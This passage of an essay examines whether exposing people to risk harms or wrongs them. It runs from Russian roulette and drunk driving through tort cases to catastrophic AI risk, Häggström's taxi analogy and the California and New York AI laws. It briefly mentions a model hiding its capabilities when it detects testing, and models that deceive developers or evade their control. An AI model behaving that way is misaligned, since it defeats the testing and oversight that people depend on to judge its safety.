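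### Full information and borrowed interests

Perry and other critics have asked which desires count. If they are the desires people actually have, risk harms only those who mind it, and people can want almost anything. If they are the desires people would have if they knew all the facts, risk seems to disappear. In Russian roulette, a fully informed person would know whether the chamber held a bullet. If it did, she would face an actual harm rather than a risk, and if it didn't, she would have no reason to mind the trigger being pulled.

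Bowen rejects the Harm View but thinks its defenders can answer this objection. They can accept that risk harms only those who mind it, since anyone who ties welfare to desire already believes that what is good for people depends on their attitudes. They can also reply that an informed person can still dislike a risk, because she can know all about her circumstances before an event without knowing how it will turn out. Bowen imagines a man who wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has an allergy, which causes a reaction half the time. If a doctor told him about the allergy and the 50% figure, he still would not know whether today's slice would cause a reaction. Bowen concedes that if earlier events determine everything that follows, complete knowledge of the circumstances would reveal the outcome too. Defenders must therefore appeal to a reasonably informed person rather than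 a fully informed one, which seems a minor change to their view.

Perry has a second objection, which this reply does not address. He distinguishes core interests, such as life, health and freedom from pain, from interests that people have only because of the core ones. My interest in not being endangered, for example, comes from my interest in not being injured. Perry proposes, somewhat tentatively, that only a setback to a core interest is a harm. He notes that we could derive interests from other interests without end, and that the further we go, the stranger it sounds to call a setback to one of them a harm.

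Placani replies that dignity is a core interest on Perry's list, so a risk that offends dignity does harm by his own standard. She accuses him of assuming his conclusion when he supposes that the risk sets back no core interest. That is a little unfair, because Perry allows that a risk may cause fright or indignity and sets such cases aside to ask whether the risk alone does harm. They might even agree that a failed murderer harms his victim, though Perry would attribute the harm to the indignity and Placani would attribute it to the risk.

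Bowen makes a similar point about desires. Dan wants it to snow so that he can ski. It snows, but he never goes skiing, so the snow does not seem to have done him any good. If getting what we want only for the sake of something else does not benefit us, then failing to get it does not harm us either. Most of us want to avoid risk only because we want to avoid injury, so the sleeper, who stays uninjured, has lost nothing she wanted for its own sake. A defender can answer that some people do want safety for its own sake. Finkelstein's argument would then show that the shooter harms those people, but playing roulette with a sleeper matters just as much if she has no such desire.

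### What the shooter takes away

The autonomy argument fits the walker better than the sleeper, who is not choosing anything. Bowen asks which valuable option the shooter removes. The shooter might have removed all of the sleeper's future options, but she only risked doing that. Bowen also objects that babies and people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease lack the kind of autonomy Oberdiek describes. On this account, a stranger who played Russian roulette with a baby would not harm it if the gun didn't fire, though the same act would harm an adult.

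A reviewer for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, adds that once the revolver clicks without firing, the victim has the same options as before. Another Jotwell contributor imagines a man sitting in a chair. A gun that will kill him only if he sits still removes one option, while a device that will kill him if he moves removes all but one. Oberdiek's argument suggests that the device is the more serious threat, but if the man plans to stay in his chair, the gun is far more likely to kill him.

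Oberdiek's best reply is that a brief loss is still a loss. If somebody locks a fire exit for an hour, the people inside lack that way out for the hour, even if no fire starts. This reply is plausible for dangers that last and for people who might have wanted the option, but much less plausible for a sleeper during the half second in which a hammer falls.

### Risk in the mind and risk in the world

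Rowe argues in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* that risk cannot harm, whether we understand probability as subjective or objective. A subjective probability is someone's degree of belief, such as Jane's 60% confidence that it will rain tomorrow. An objective probability does not depend on what anyone thinks. It is commonly defined by frequency, as when a fair coin lands tails about half the time over a very long run of tosses.

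Rowe argues that a subjective risk is not a harm. He imagines that Beth aims a revolver at Adam, who does not see her, and pulls the trigger. She reasonably believes that she has loaded one bullet and has a one-in-six chance of killing him, but the bullet is a blank and the chance is zero. Rowe reasons that the risk exists only in Beth's mind, so it cannot set back Adam's interests. He thinks the example also defeats Oberdiek's view, which measures risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have, because the blank would fool a reasonable person too.

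Oberdiek might reply that even misleading evidence can restrict people's lives. If every inspection suggests that a bridge is unsafe, the town closes it and people drive the long way round, though the bridge might have stood for another century. But the drivers lose time because somebody knew of the evidence and acted on it, which nobody does in Adam's case.

In Rowe's example of objective risk, Beth connects a loaded gun to a lottery machine with twenty balls. The gun points at Adam and fires if ball 13 comes out, so a single draw gives him a 5% chance of being shot. Rowe argues that any harm from the risk must occur while the balls are tumbling, because there is no risk until Beth switches the machine on and nothing is left to chance once a ball comes out. Rowe then imagines a perfect predictor who knows all the causes at work and foresees that ball 13 will stay in the machine. A guardian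 of Adam's interests who had this prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk. Rowe concludes that the tumbling balls do Adam no more harm than an empty gun would.

The defender can object that Rowe has again brought in knowledge of the outcome. Without the prediction, the guardian would gladly pay. Rowe answers that this makes our ignorance the source of the harm, which takes us back to subjective risk. The defender would do better to change the machine so that the decay of a radioactive atom fires the gun. On the usual understanding of quantum physics, no knowledge of earlier causes would let anyone predict exactly when the atom will decay, so even the best-informed guardian would pay to have the gun disconnected. This weakens the predictor example, but the guardian would be paying to keep Adam from getting shot, which does not show that Adam has lost anything if the atom never decays.

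Rowe replies to Placani that Beth insults Adam's dignity just as much with the blank as with a live bullet, so if he suffers a harm, it comes from how she treats him and not from any objective risk.

Stefánsson defends the opposite view in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*. The paper opens with a different Beth, who has a heart condition that could kill her under enough stress. She never experiences that much stress and dies without learning of the condition. Nobody imposed this risk on her, so nobody has disrespected her, and if the condition made her life worse, the fragility itself must be the reason. It seems natural to say that something was wrong with her heart, but less natural to say that she was worse off for it.

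### The same shock twice

Bowen's last objection applies to all versions of the Harm View. Suppose someone exposes one person to a 50% chance of an electric shock and another to a 25% chance of the same shock. If the shock does 100 units of harm, and risk does harm in proportion to its probability, the first person suffers 50 units from the risk and the second 25. If both get the shock, their totals are 150 and 125. But it is hard to believe that the first is worse off from the same shock because hers was more likely. This is even clearer with lightning, since nobody would think that a strike does more harm to a golfer on a hilltop than to one in a valley.

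Finkelstein and Placani reply that the final injury absorbs the harm of the risk. Placani compares the risk to a seed that becomes part of the plant it grows into. Each person's total harm is then 100 units. But the shock adds only 50 units for the first person and 75 for the second, so the same shock harms them by different amounts.

A defender could say that a non-refundable deposit works this way. The buyer loses it if the sale falls through, but it counts towards the price if the sale goes ahead, and a bigger deposit leaves less to pay. So the arithmetic is coherent, but the defender still needs a reason to think that risk behaves like a deposit, and Bowen doubts that anyone can supply a good one.

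Bowen concludes that risk is either never harmful or harmful only in a small range of cases, so its moral importance must lie elsewhere. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about the sleeper, but their case against Oberdiek is weaker when a danger lasts for years and people have to plan their lives around it. Placani's claim about deliberate attempts is plausible even if Rowe is right about the source of the harm.

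### Fear, precaution and changed plans

Maheshwari distinguishes two claims that go by the same name. The first, which Maheshwari rejects, is that being at risk is itself a harm because it frustrates a preference or reduces autonomy. The second is that being at risk leads to harm, for instance by causing psychological distress. Maheshwari accepts this, but thinks it explains the wrong of imposing risk only in a narrow range of cases.

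In Bowen's story, these further harms could begin the next morning, if the shooter tells the sleeper what she did. The sleeper might become frightened, buy a lock, stay with friends or move out. Her loss of sleep, money and a home would count as injuries without any theory of risk, and they would remain even if there turned out to be no danger.

People who fear an AI catastrophe could suffer in the same way now. Some may lie awake, abandon a long training course, stop saving for retirement or decide against having children. To show this, researchers would have to measure anxiety on a clinical scale, or record what people decide about work, savings and family, and follow the same people for several years. A poll in which people say that AI worries them would not be enough, because they may still sleep well, or may be worried about their jobs rather than a catastrophe. Researchers would also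 need a comparison group of similar people who had heard little about catastrophe, because anxious people may be more likely to seek out frightening news.

The cost of precautions is easier to document. If a hospital buys extra backup systems because it expects AI to make cyberattacks worse, it has an invoice for them. But hospitals also face ordinary cyberattacks, so only the spending added because of AI counts, and only if the hospital is preparing for attacks on a catastrophic scale.

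None of this evidence would show that the danger is real or who is to blame for the fear. If a company builds something dangerous and a newspaper reports it accurately, the company is a cause of the readers' distress and can fairly be held responsible for it. If the danger is imaginary, whoever spread the story is to blame instead.

Catastrophic AI risk has not led most people to change their lives. Some philosophers think these people may still lose something, because risk undermines a person's ability to make reasonable plans. Bowen agrees with those who reply that a person can enjoy the benefits of planning as long as she believes she is safe. For example, a woman who saves to retire in 2060 and never thinks about AI has the comfort of her plan today, whatever happens later.

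### How courts have divided

Courts face the same question when people sue over dangers that have not yet hurt them. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2023; a different Perry) challenge the traditional rule that exposing someone to a risk, however unreasonable, gives her no claim for compensation. They discuss Michael Buckley, a pipe fitter whose employer, a railway, negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. He had no symptoms when he sued. In 1997 the US Supreme Court denied him both damages for his fear of cancer and a lump sum to pay for future check-ups.

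Other courts have been more willing to award the cost of medical monitoring. In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), residents of a New Jersey town sued because chemicals from a landfill had polluted their well water. The state's supreme court let them recover monitoring costs but refused damages for their increased risk of disease, which nobody had quantified. In 2005, however, Michigan's supreme court refused even monitoring costs to people whose land Dow Chemical had contaminated with dioxin, because they had no present physical injury.

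The New Jersey decision does not imply that risk is a harm, because an award of monitoring costs covers something the plaintiff has to buy now. Geistfeld (2024) treats that cost as an economic loss. American law generally requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others physically, but it imposes no general duty to avoid accidentally causing them financial loss. Courts worry that such a duty would make defendants liable for unpredictable sums out of proportion to their fault. For example, a chemical that reaches a million people could lead to a million bills for scans, most of which would find nothing.

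In cases about the "loss of a chance", courts seem to come closer to treating risk as an injury. In a typical case, a doctor carelessly misses a disease that will probably kill the patient, and the delay reduces his chance of survival. In 1983 the Supreme Court of Washington allowed a claim by the family of a man whose chance of surviving lung cancer had fallen from 39% to 25%. The House of Lords took the opposite view in *Hotson* (1987). A hospital had failed to diagnose a boy's injured hip for five days, and the judge found a 75% chance that he would have become disabled anyway. The trial court awarded him a quarter of the full damages, but the Lords overturned the award.

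Jotwell's reviewer takes the slow spread of such claims in medical cases as a sign that Oberdiek's intuition is deeply held. But the man with lung cancer had died and the boy was disabled, so neither case involved a pure risk. The courts were mostly deciding what to do when nobody can prove that the doctor's mistake caused the harm. A patient who recovers fully after a careless misdiagnosis is in the same position as the sleeper, and these decisions do little to help such a patient.

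Legal scholars have also resisted the idea that exposure is a harm. *Unrealized Torts* (2002) argues that negligence law requires people to take care not to injure others, not to avoid creating risks, so a person who faces a heightened risk of illness cannot make her claim valid by calling the risk itself a harm. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that if liability requires harm, then imposing a risk, understood as a long-run frequency, should be neither a crime nor a ground for a lawsuit.

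The US Supreme Court dealt with the question most directly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had wrongly flagged the 8,185 people in the lawsuit as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent businesses misleading reports on 1,853 of them, while the alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in its files. By five votes to four, the Court held that these 6,332 could not sue for damages over the alerts, because a risk of future harm is not by itself a concrete injury. The majority gave the example of a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, and said she would have no grounds for a lawsuit. The dissenters would have let all 8,185 sue, because the company had violated rights that Congress gave to each of them.

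The majority accepted that a person may ask a court to stop a risk that is sufficiently imminent and substantial, but a federal court will not award money for the risk alone. This distinction fits Rowe's lottery machine fairly well. Adam has good reason to want the machine switched off while the balls are tumbling, but once a harmless ball has come out, it is hard to say what anyone should pay him for.

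### Has catastrophic AI risk hurt anyone yet?

Nobody knows yet whether the risk from AI will turn out to be a pure risk, meaning one that never results in harm. A person who says that it has hurt no one can therefore only be talking about the time up to now.

If Finkelstein is right, that statement is false for everyone who would prefer not to face the danger, provided the danger exists. But the size of the injury is hard to believe. The forecasting tournament's 3% chance of extinction came to 240 million expected deaths. If risk does harm in proportion to its probability, as in the example of the shocks, people alive now would already have suffered as much harm as 240 million deaths would do, even if nobody ever died. Finkelstein could choose a less extreme scale, but she also needs an objective risk, and the published figures for AI are degrees of belief. We cannot use them to determine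 how large an injury she should count, or whether there is one.

Oberdiek can use such figures because he relies on the evidence available to a reasonable person. A worldwide danger is unusual because nobody can move away from it. But it affects every option about equally, so it leaves many everyday choices unchanged. It does more damage to plans whose benefits take decades to arrive. On his account, the statement would be false if the danger were large enough to make such plans unreasonable, but a small risk would not make them so.

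AI developers do not aim to kill people, so Placani's main argument does not apply to them. It would apply to a terrorist group that tried and failed to make a pathogen with an AI model, since the group would have harmed the people it was trying to kill. Placani leaves open whether a careless developer also denies people's standing.

Maheshwari treats the question as partly empirical. The claim that no one has been injured is false if the risk has made even one person ill with worry, though it may still be true of nearly everyone else.

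Perry, Rowe and Bowen could accept the statement that nobody has been hurt, apart from the fear and expense that some people already bear. But all three hold that imposing a risk on someone can wrong them without harming them. On this view, the sleeper's housemate could truthfully say the next morning that nobody got hurt and still have wronged the sleeper.

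## How imposing a risk can be wrong without injuring anyone

When the housemate says that nobody got hurt, she is stating a fact and offering it as an excuse. The fact excuses her only if we add a premise that people who talk this way seldom state:

1. An act wrongs someone only if it injures someone.
2. The game of roulette injured no one.
3. Therefore, the game wronged no one.

The second step is true if the critics of the Harm View are right. But the excuse also depends on the first step, which is much harder to believe.

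### The drunk driver who gets home

Suppose two men leave a bar equally drunk and drive along the same road at the same speed. A child runs out in front of one of them, and he kills her. The other gets home without meeting anyone. Almost everyone believes the second man also did something wrong, though he injured nobody. Both men made the same choice with the same information, and they differ only in whether a child ran in front of them. If an act could be wrong only when it injured someone, a police officer who stopped the second man halfway home would have been interfering with an innocent person.

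Some theorists have nonetheless come close to accepting the premise. Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, collects examples from philosophers and lawyers who rely on rights rather than adding up costs and benefits. One is the philosopher Judith Thomson, who considered much the same game of roulette and wrote that it was not obvious that the shooter had infringed any of the victim's rights. Another example is the duty not to injure that John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky defend in *Unrealized Torts*.

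Fried objects that nobody can use such a duty to decide what to do. Before setting out, a driver may know roughly how dangerous the trip is, but he can't know whether a child will run out. Under this duty, a building inspector would have to wait for a scaffold to collapse before saying that the builders had put it up badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes the same problem for utilitarians who judge a decision by how things actually turn out. On their view, engineers who send a very heavy load across a bridge without reinforcing it, despite a 50% chance of collapse, make the right decision if the bridge holds.

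Fried thinks the premise appeals to legal theorists because they mostly study lawsuits. A person who sues for damages seeks compensation for a loss, so she has to show that she suffered one. Whether the defendant should have acted as he did is a separate question. When the US Supreme Court refused to compensate Michael Buckley for his fear of cancer, it did not decide that the railway had been right to expose him to asbestos.

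Goldberg and Zipursky have a reason for requiring an injury before people can sue. Most drivers are careless now and then, and the rule gives them some freedom from lawsuits when their carelessness injures no one. Fried replies that if nobody could judge conduct until it hurt someone, every dangerous act would be permitted and victims would get only money afterwards. That is a good reply to that premise, but a limit on private lawsuits is easier to defend, because the police can still arrest a drunk driver whom nobody can sue.

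### A right not to be put at risk

*Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy, 1997) proposes that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. On this account, the driver who got home did wrong by infringing the right of everyone near the road, though he hit none of them. McCarthy argues that the same right explains why a bystander may use force to stop someone playing Russian roulette on a sleeping person, why the state may punish the player, and why a researcher may expose a willing volunteer to radiation but not a person who refuses.

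Thomson, on whose work McCarthy builds, argued against such a right, partly because it would count trivial acts as infringements. Driving past somebody might give her a one-in-ten-million chance of death, and it seems odd to say that every passing driver infringes her rights. A more practical version of this worry is that the right would forbid almost everything. Even making toast carries a tiny chance of a fire that kills a neighbour, as Smith (2024) points out in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*. Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* calls this the "Paralysis Problem" and examines two replies. One is that a risk infringes rights only if it exceeds some threshold. The other is that small risks do infringe rights, but people may sometimes infringe them if they accept a duty to compensate.

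A minimum probability below which a risk violates no one's rights is hard to defend. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation, and doubted that any cut-off would be credible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he observed that believers in natural rights think stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If they accept no minimum size for harms that are certain, it is unclear why they should accept a minimum probability for risks.

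A threshold also gives strange results. Smith imagines a man who picks one revolver at random from a hundred thousand, only one of which has a bullet in it, then spins the cylinder and fires at someone's head. With six chambers in each revolver, the chance of death is one in 600,000. If the threshold were one in 500,000, he would infringe no right. Yet we would still think a bystander may use force to stop him, and that no amount of fun could justify the game.

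In another of McCarthy's examples, a man wants to get rid of a noxious chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a one-in-100,000 chance of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a one-in-a-million chance. If a risk had to exceed a threshold between these two figures to infringe someone's rights, only dumping the chemical in the pond would do so. But if the risks are independent, using the river has about a 63% chance of killing at least one person.

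McCarthy therefore applies the right to every risk, however small, but denies that it is absolute. If I need a drug to save my life and you have plenty of it but are away on holiday, I may take some from your house, though I infringe your property rights and owe you compensation. Following Thomson, McCarthy holds that infringing a right is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. The burden of a risk is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm weighs as much as a 1% chance of a hundred-unit harm. A modest benefit is enough to justify an ordinary drive, but speeding needs a much larger one, such as getting a critically injured person to hospital. In normal circumstances, no benefit would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent.

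This avoids paralysis, but Smith argues that it makes rights very easy to override, since the pleasure of toast would be enough. McCarthy also has to explain why we may make toast but may not play the game with a hundred thousand revolvers, even for the same pleasure and at the same risk. McCarthy suggests that the shooter intends to impose the risk, whereas the cook only foresees it. Smith replies with the example of a man whose toaster is broken and who agrees to play the revolver game in exchange for toast. He acts almost as badly as someone who wants to endanger people, even though he has no such wish.

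The puzzle remains unsolved, but it concerns very small risks. A developer who accepts a risk estimate close to the 5% median in the survey by Grace and colleagues can't defend a new model by pointing out that ordinary products such as toasters also carry some risk.

### Paying for a risk

Promising to pay for any injury that results may not make it permissible to impose a serious risk. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks why we should not permit any act, even an assault, if the attacker fully compensates the victim. Part of his answer is that some injuries may be beyond compensation. He also thinks the arrangement is unfair, because the person who acts gets the whole gain. If you would pay $5,000 for permission to do something to me and I would accept $1,000, we could bargain over the difference, but if you act first and pay me $1,000 afterwards, you keep all of it.

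Nozick's main answer is that some acts frighten people even when victims will be compensated. Someone who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke his arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour was lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll give you $2,000", he will spend the month jumping at noises. Many other people would be frightened too, and no attacker would compensate those whose arms he never broke. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in prohibiting such acts. By contrast, he says, people do not dread temporarily losing a car if they know they will be fully compensated.

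This argument works less well for dangers that people do not know about. The sleeper felt no fear, and many people never think about an AI catastrophe. Nozick might answer that people would be afraid if they knew they lived under a system that allowed such risks, but then the objection depends on how much they know.

Thomson objected that a right against risk would oblige people to pay everyone they endanger, even those who come to no harm. McCarthy replies that a guarantee of compensation for any injury can serve as the payment. If I impose a risk on you and am certain to compensate you fully for any injury, you are no worse off on balance, so I owe nothing more if you escape unhurt. This would explain why a driver who kills a child owes much more than one who hits nobody, though both did the same wrong. The guarantee is also convenient because nobody has to calculate the probability of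 injury or find everyone who faced the risk.

The guarantee of compensation is worthless for human extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or receive the money. For smaller catastrophes, it is worth only as much as the company's assets and insurance. An AI developer that has imposed a serious risk therefore can't guarantee that it will pay for any harm that results, and McCarthy's reason for asking nothing of people whose risks turn out harmless does not apply to the developer.

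### Exchanging risks fairly

Drivers endanger one another, but each gets to use the roads. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson bases a more general answer on this kind of exchange. He starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, though other considerations can override it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. The risks can differ in kind. A woman who never drives may benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and other people may accept the risk of a fire from her gas stove.

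This explains well why drunk driving is wrong even when it injures no one. Letting everyone drive sober makes nearly everyone better off, but letting everyone drive drunk would add a great deal of danger for very little benefit. The drunk driver may claim the advantages of the first rule, but that rule doesn't permit what he does.

AI is a harder case because a few companies create the risk of a catastrophe, while a farmer who bears that risk does nothing comparably dangerous to their staff. She may still benefit if AI produces better crops or medicines. But Hansson asks whether the system works to *her* advantage, so large benefits for shareholders or patients elsewhere are not enough. A man with a fatal illness might reasonably accept a higher risk than a healthy twenty-year-old would in return for faster research, so it is difficult to find one level of risk that is advantageous to both.

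Fried doubts that anyone who rejects cost-benefit analysis can say which risks are wrong to impose. Nearly every act poses some risk, so if "harm" includes risk, we would have to forbid almost everything. If it doesn't, we could forbid nothing in advance, because no injury has happened yet. Most rights theorists add that the conduct must be "wrongful" or "unreasonable". Fried finds that they usually explain these words by weighing the size and likelihood of the harm against the benefits of the activity, much as a cost-benefit analyst would. This objection applies directly to McCarthy's balancing. Hansson could reply that he cares how the benefits are distributed, but he still has to say how much advantage justifies how much risk.

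Fried allows that fairness can support giving extra weight to some people's losses. There are other reasons to depart from a simple sum. Many people would rather accept a one-in-1,000 chance of killing one person than a one-in-100,000 chance of killing fifty, because they especially want to avoid large disasters. By the standard calculation, this preference is mistaken, since the expected loss is twice as large in the first case.

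But Fried doesn't support the claim "Nobody got hurt, so I did nothing wrong," because a cost-benefit analyst has to judge a decision by what people could have known when they made it. McCarthy, Hansson and Fried disagree about how to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, but none of them makes the answer depend on whether anyone was hurt in a particular case.

### The taxi and the lifting bridge

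The mathematician Olle Häggström applies this reasoning to AI developers in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He describes a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives as a canal bridge begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car, so any sensible passenger would refuse.

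Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thinks three differences give Altman more reason for restraint: nobody has a reliable probability for a catastrophe caused by an AI model, far more is at stake, and Altman has not asked the rest of humanity for permission, whereas the driver asked his passengers.

The second difference is less one-sided, because the stakes include AI's benefits as well as its dangers, as Häggström acknowledges. Five minutes is a poor comparison for a cure that could save a passenger's life. If the taxi were taking a dying woman to hospital, the driver's suggestion would no longer be absurd. Häggström believes the possible loss is still many orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of releasing a product. That is plausible when weighing one chatbot release against a substantial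 chance of extinction, but less obvious when weighing AI development as a whole.

OpenAI could have been wrong to release GPT-5 in August 2025 even though no catastrophe followed, contrary to the "no injury, no wrong" premise. Häggström gives a historical example that shows why. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so in one sense there was no danger at all. But the people in charge did not know that, and we should judge their decision by the evidence they had. We should judge AI developers the same way, even if someone later proves that a catastrophe was impossible.

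Häggström points to a similar passage in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, an earlier model. The company concluded that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources on its own, but added that fully describing such risks would need more research. Whether releasing the model in 2023 was reckless depends on how strong the company's evidence was, since scientists often recommend more research even when they are nearly certain.

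### The Faust parameter

Anyone who thinks some chance of catastrophe is too small to matter has to say how small. Häggström would not object to a chance of 10<sup>-30</sup>, because crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of setting off a global disaster. He hesitates over one in a million, because he takes the expected deaths very seriously but is wary of calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

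The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name their "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development. He gives his own as 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson thinks that many other things could wipe us out even without advanced AI, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth the risk.

Aaronson's argument depends on how dangerous the world is without AI. Suppose the other dangers have a 5% chance of causing extinction, and AI would halve this to 2.5% while adding an independent 2% risk of its own. The chance of survival would rise from 95% to 0.98 × 0.975, or about 95.6%. But if the other dangers amount to only 1%, an AI that added the same 2% risk would lower the chance of survival from 99% to 98%, even if it removed all the other dangers. The argument also depends on the alternative.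 If developers could get the same protection at a risk of 0.5% by moving more slowly, the other dangers would not justify accepting 2%, unless the delay itself was very dangerous.

Häggström gives no figure of his own, saying only that it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. Many experts would dispute that estimate. He argues that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model, and that current safety tests cannot show this. For example, a capable model might recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do.

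He also warns against applying the parameter to each release separately. If Altman may accept a 2% chance of extinction for GPT-5, he could presumably accept another 2% for GPT-6, and other companies could do the same. If each release carries an independent 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98<sup>n</sup>. That is about 82% after ten releases and 49% after 35, when extinction would be more likely than survival. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, each one could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

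Aaronson does not make this mistake, since Häggström presents the 2% as a limit for continued AI development, not for a single product. The assumption of independence is also questionable. If the only uncertainty is whether a training method that all the companies share is fatal, one safe release could show that the method is safe, and the next 34 would add no risk. But newer models are usually more capable, so the risk per release could rise. In either case, a company that reports only the risk of its next model leaves out most of what people need to know. A driver who goes home drunk every Friday similarly understates his risk if he considers each trip on its own.

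### Consent and the veto

An AI developer with a Faust parameter of 2% is risking everyone else's life as well as his own, whereas the Faust of legend staked only his own soul. Being willing to take a risk does not normally entitle someone to impose it on others. Doctors deal with this problem by asking for informed consent, so that a patient who understands the dangers of an operation can accept or refuse them.

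Applying this rule to AI would mean asking eight billion people, any one of whom could say no. Häggström, drawing on Hansson, notes that a veto for everyone would in effect prohibit all large engineering projects and halt technological progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty for cars, since any resident could stop everyone else from driving in her town. But Hansson thinks it is wrong to call an arrangement "informed consent" if people cannot opt out of it.

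This does not mean that a developer may ignore what people want. McCarthy thinks that a person who infringes a right should ask for consent first, unless asking would be too onerous. Asking is often too onerous when a risk falls on very many people or when nobody knows who they are. But this exception applies only to risks whose benefits already justify them. If a risk is too great to impose on someone without her consent, the difficulty of asking her does not make it acceptable.

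Häggström proposes that the companies should need democratic approval, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks this is necessary even if no catastrophe occurs, because the companies' plans would transform work and society. With elections, no single person could block those plans, but the losing minority would still face a risk it had voted against. Each election would also cover only one country, and American voters cannot consent for people in Kenya. Still, a vote would give at least some of the people at risk a say in a decision that a few executives now make.

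### Laws that do not wait for an injury

Legislatures already regulate many risks before anyone gets hurt. Fried mentions drunk driving, building codes, workplace rules and the approval a company needs before selling a new drug. The Model Penal Code, which American legal scholars published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, describes criminal conduct as conduct that "inflicts or threatens" substantial harm.

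The code's offence of reckless endangerment covers the sleeper's housemate almost exactly. A person commits it by recklessly doing something that puts, or may put, someone else in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody gets hurt. "Recklessly" means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. The code presumes both recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a gun at another person, even if the person holding the gun believes it is empty.

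An AI developer could not answer such a charge by saying that no catastrophe had happened. The company would have to argue that the risk was insubstantial, that it did not know about the risk, or that the benefits justified the risk.

Prosecutors have to prove that a danger existed, but under the precautionary principle, governments may act against a suspected danger to health or the environment before the evidence is conclusive. The principle appears in the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration and in European Union law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that this principle, together with the human right to life, already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal meaning, so governments could contest the obligation. They found that AI rules at the time dealt with matters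 such as privacy and consumer safety but not with extinction.

California has since come closer to addressing that problem with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

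The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. An incident can be reportable even if no one is injured, for example when a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls in a way that substantially increases catastrophic risk.

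New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of harming at least 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in return for amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law, including its definition of catastrophic risk, close to California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

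A company can break either law without hurting anyone, for instance by failing to report an incident. But neither law sets a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe. A developer could publish its framework, follow it, report everything on time and still release a model that it believed had a 2% chance of causing human extinction.

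## Victims who cannot be named in advance

A developer assessing catastrophic risk under SB 53 can estimate the chance of a deadly incident, but usually nobody can know in advance who would be killed.

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling described how weakly people respond to victims who cannot be named in advance. If a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, he wrote, strangers will send many small donations. But if people hear that without a sales tax Massachusetts hospitals will decline and slightly more patients will die, hardly anyone will weep or send a cheque. The girl is an identified life, while the patients are statistical lives because nobody can tell beforehand which of them will die. They are as real as the girl, and the tax might save more than one of them.

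Schelling made a similar comparison, according to Econlib. A community will often spend millions of dollars to rescue a trapped miner, yet balk at paying $200,000 for a guardrail that would prevent about one death a year on its roads. Schelling did not consider this irrational, because he thought accepting a small risk on the road was very different from abandoning someone everyone knows is in distress.

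Economists usually value statistical lives by what people would pay for small changes in their own risk. If each of 100,000 residents would pay $100 to lower their chance of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The method makes no sense for the miner, who would give everything he owns to get out, so a town can reasonably spend more on rescuing him. But this does not explain why the town refuses to buy the guardrail, which costs far less than the residents' choices imply it is worth to them.

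Schelling's contrast raises the psychological question of whether people find a harm easier to excuse when they cannot name its victims. It also raises the moral question of whether unnamed victims have weaker claims, which no experiment can settle.

### Generosity toward unnamed victims

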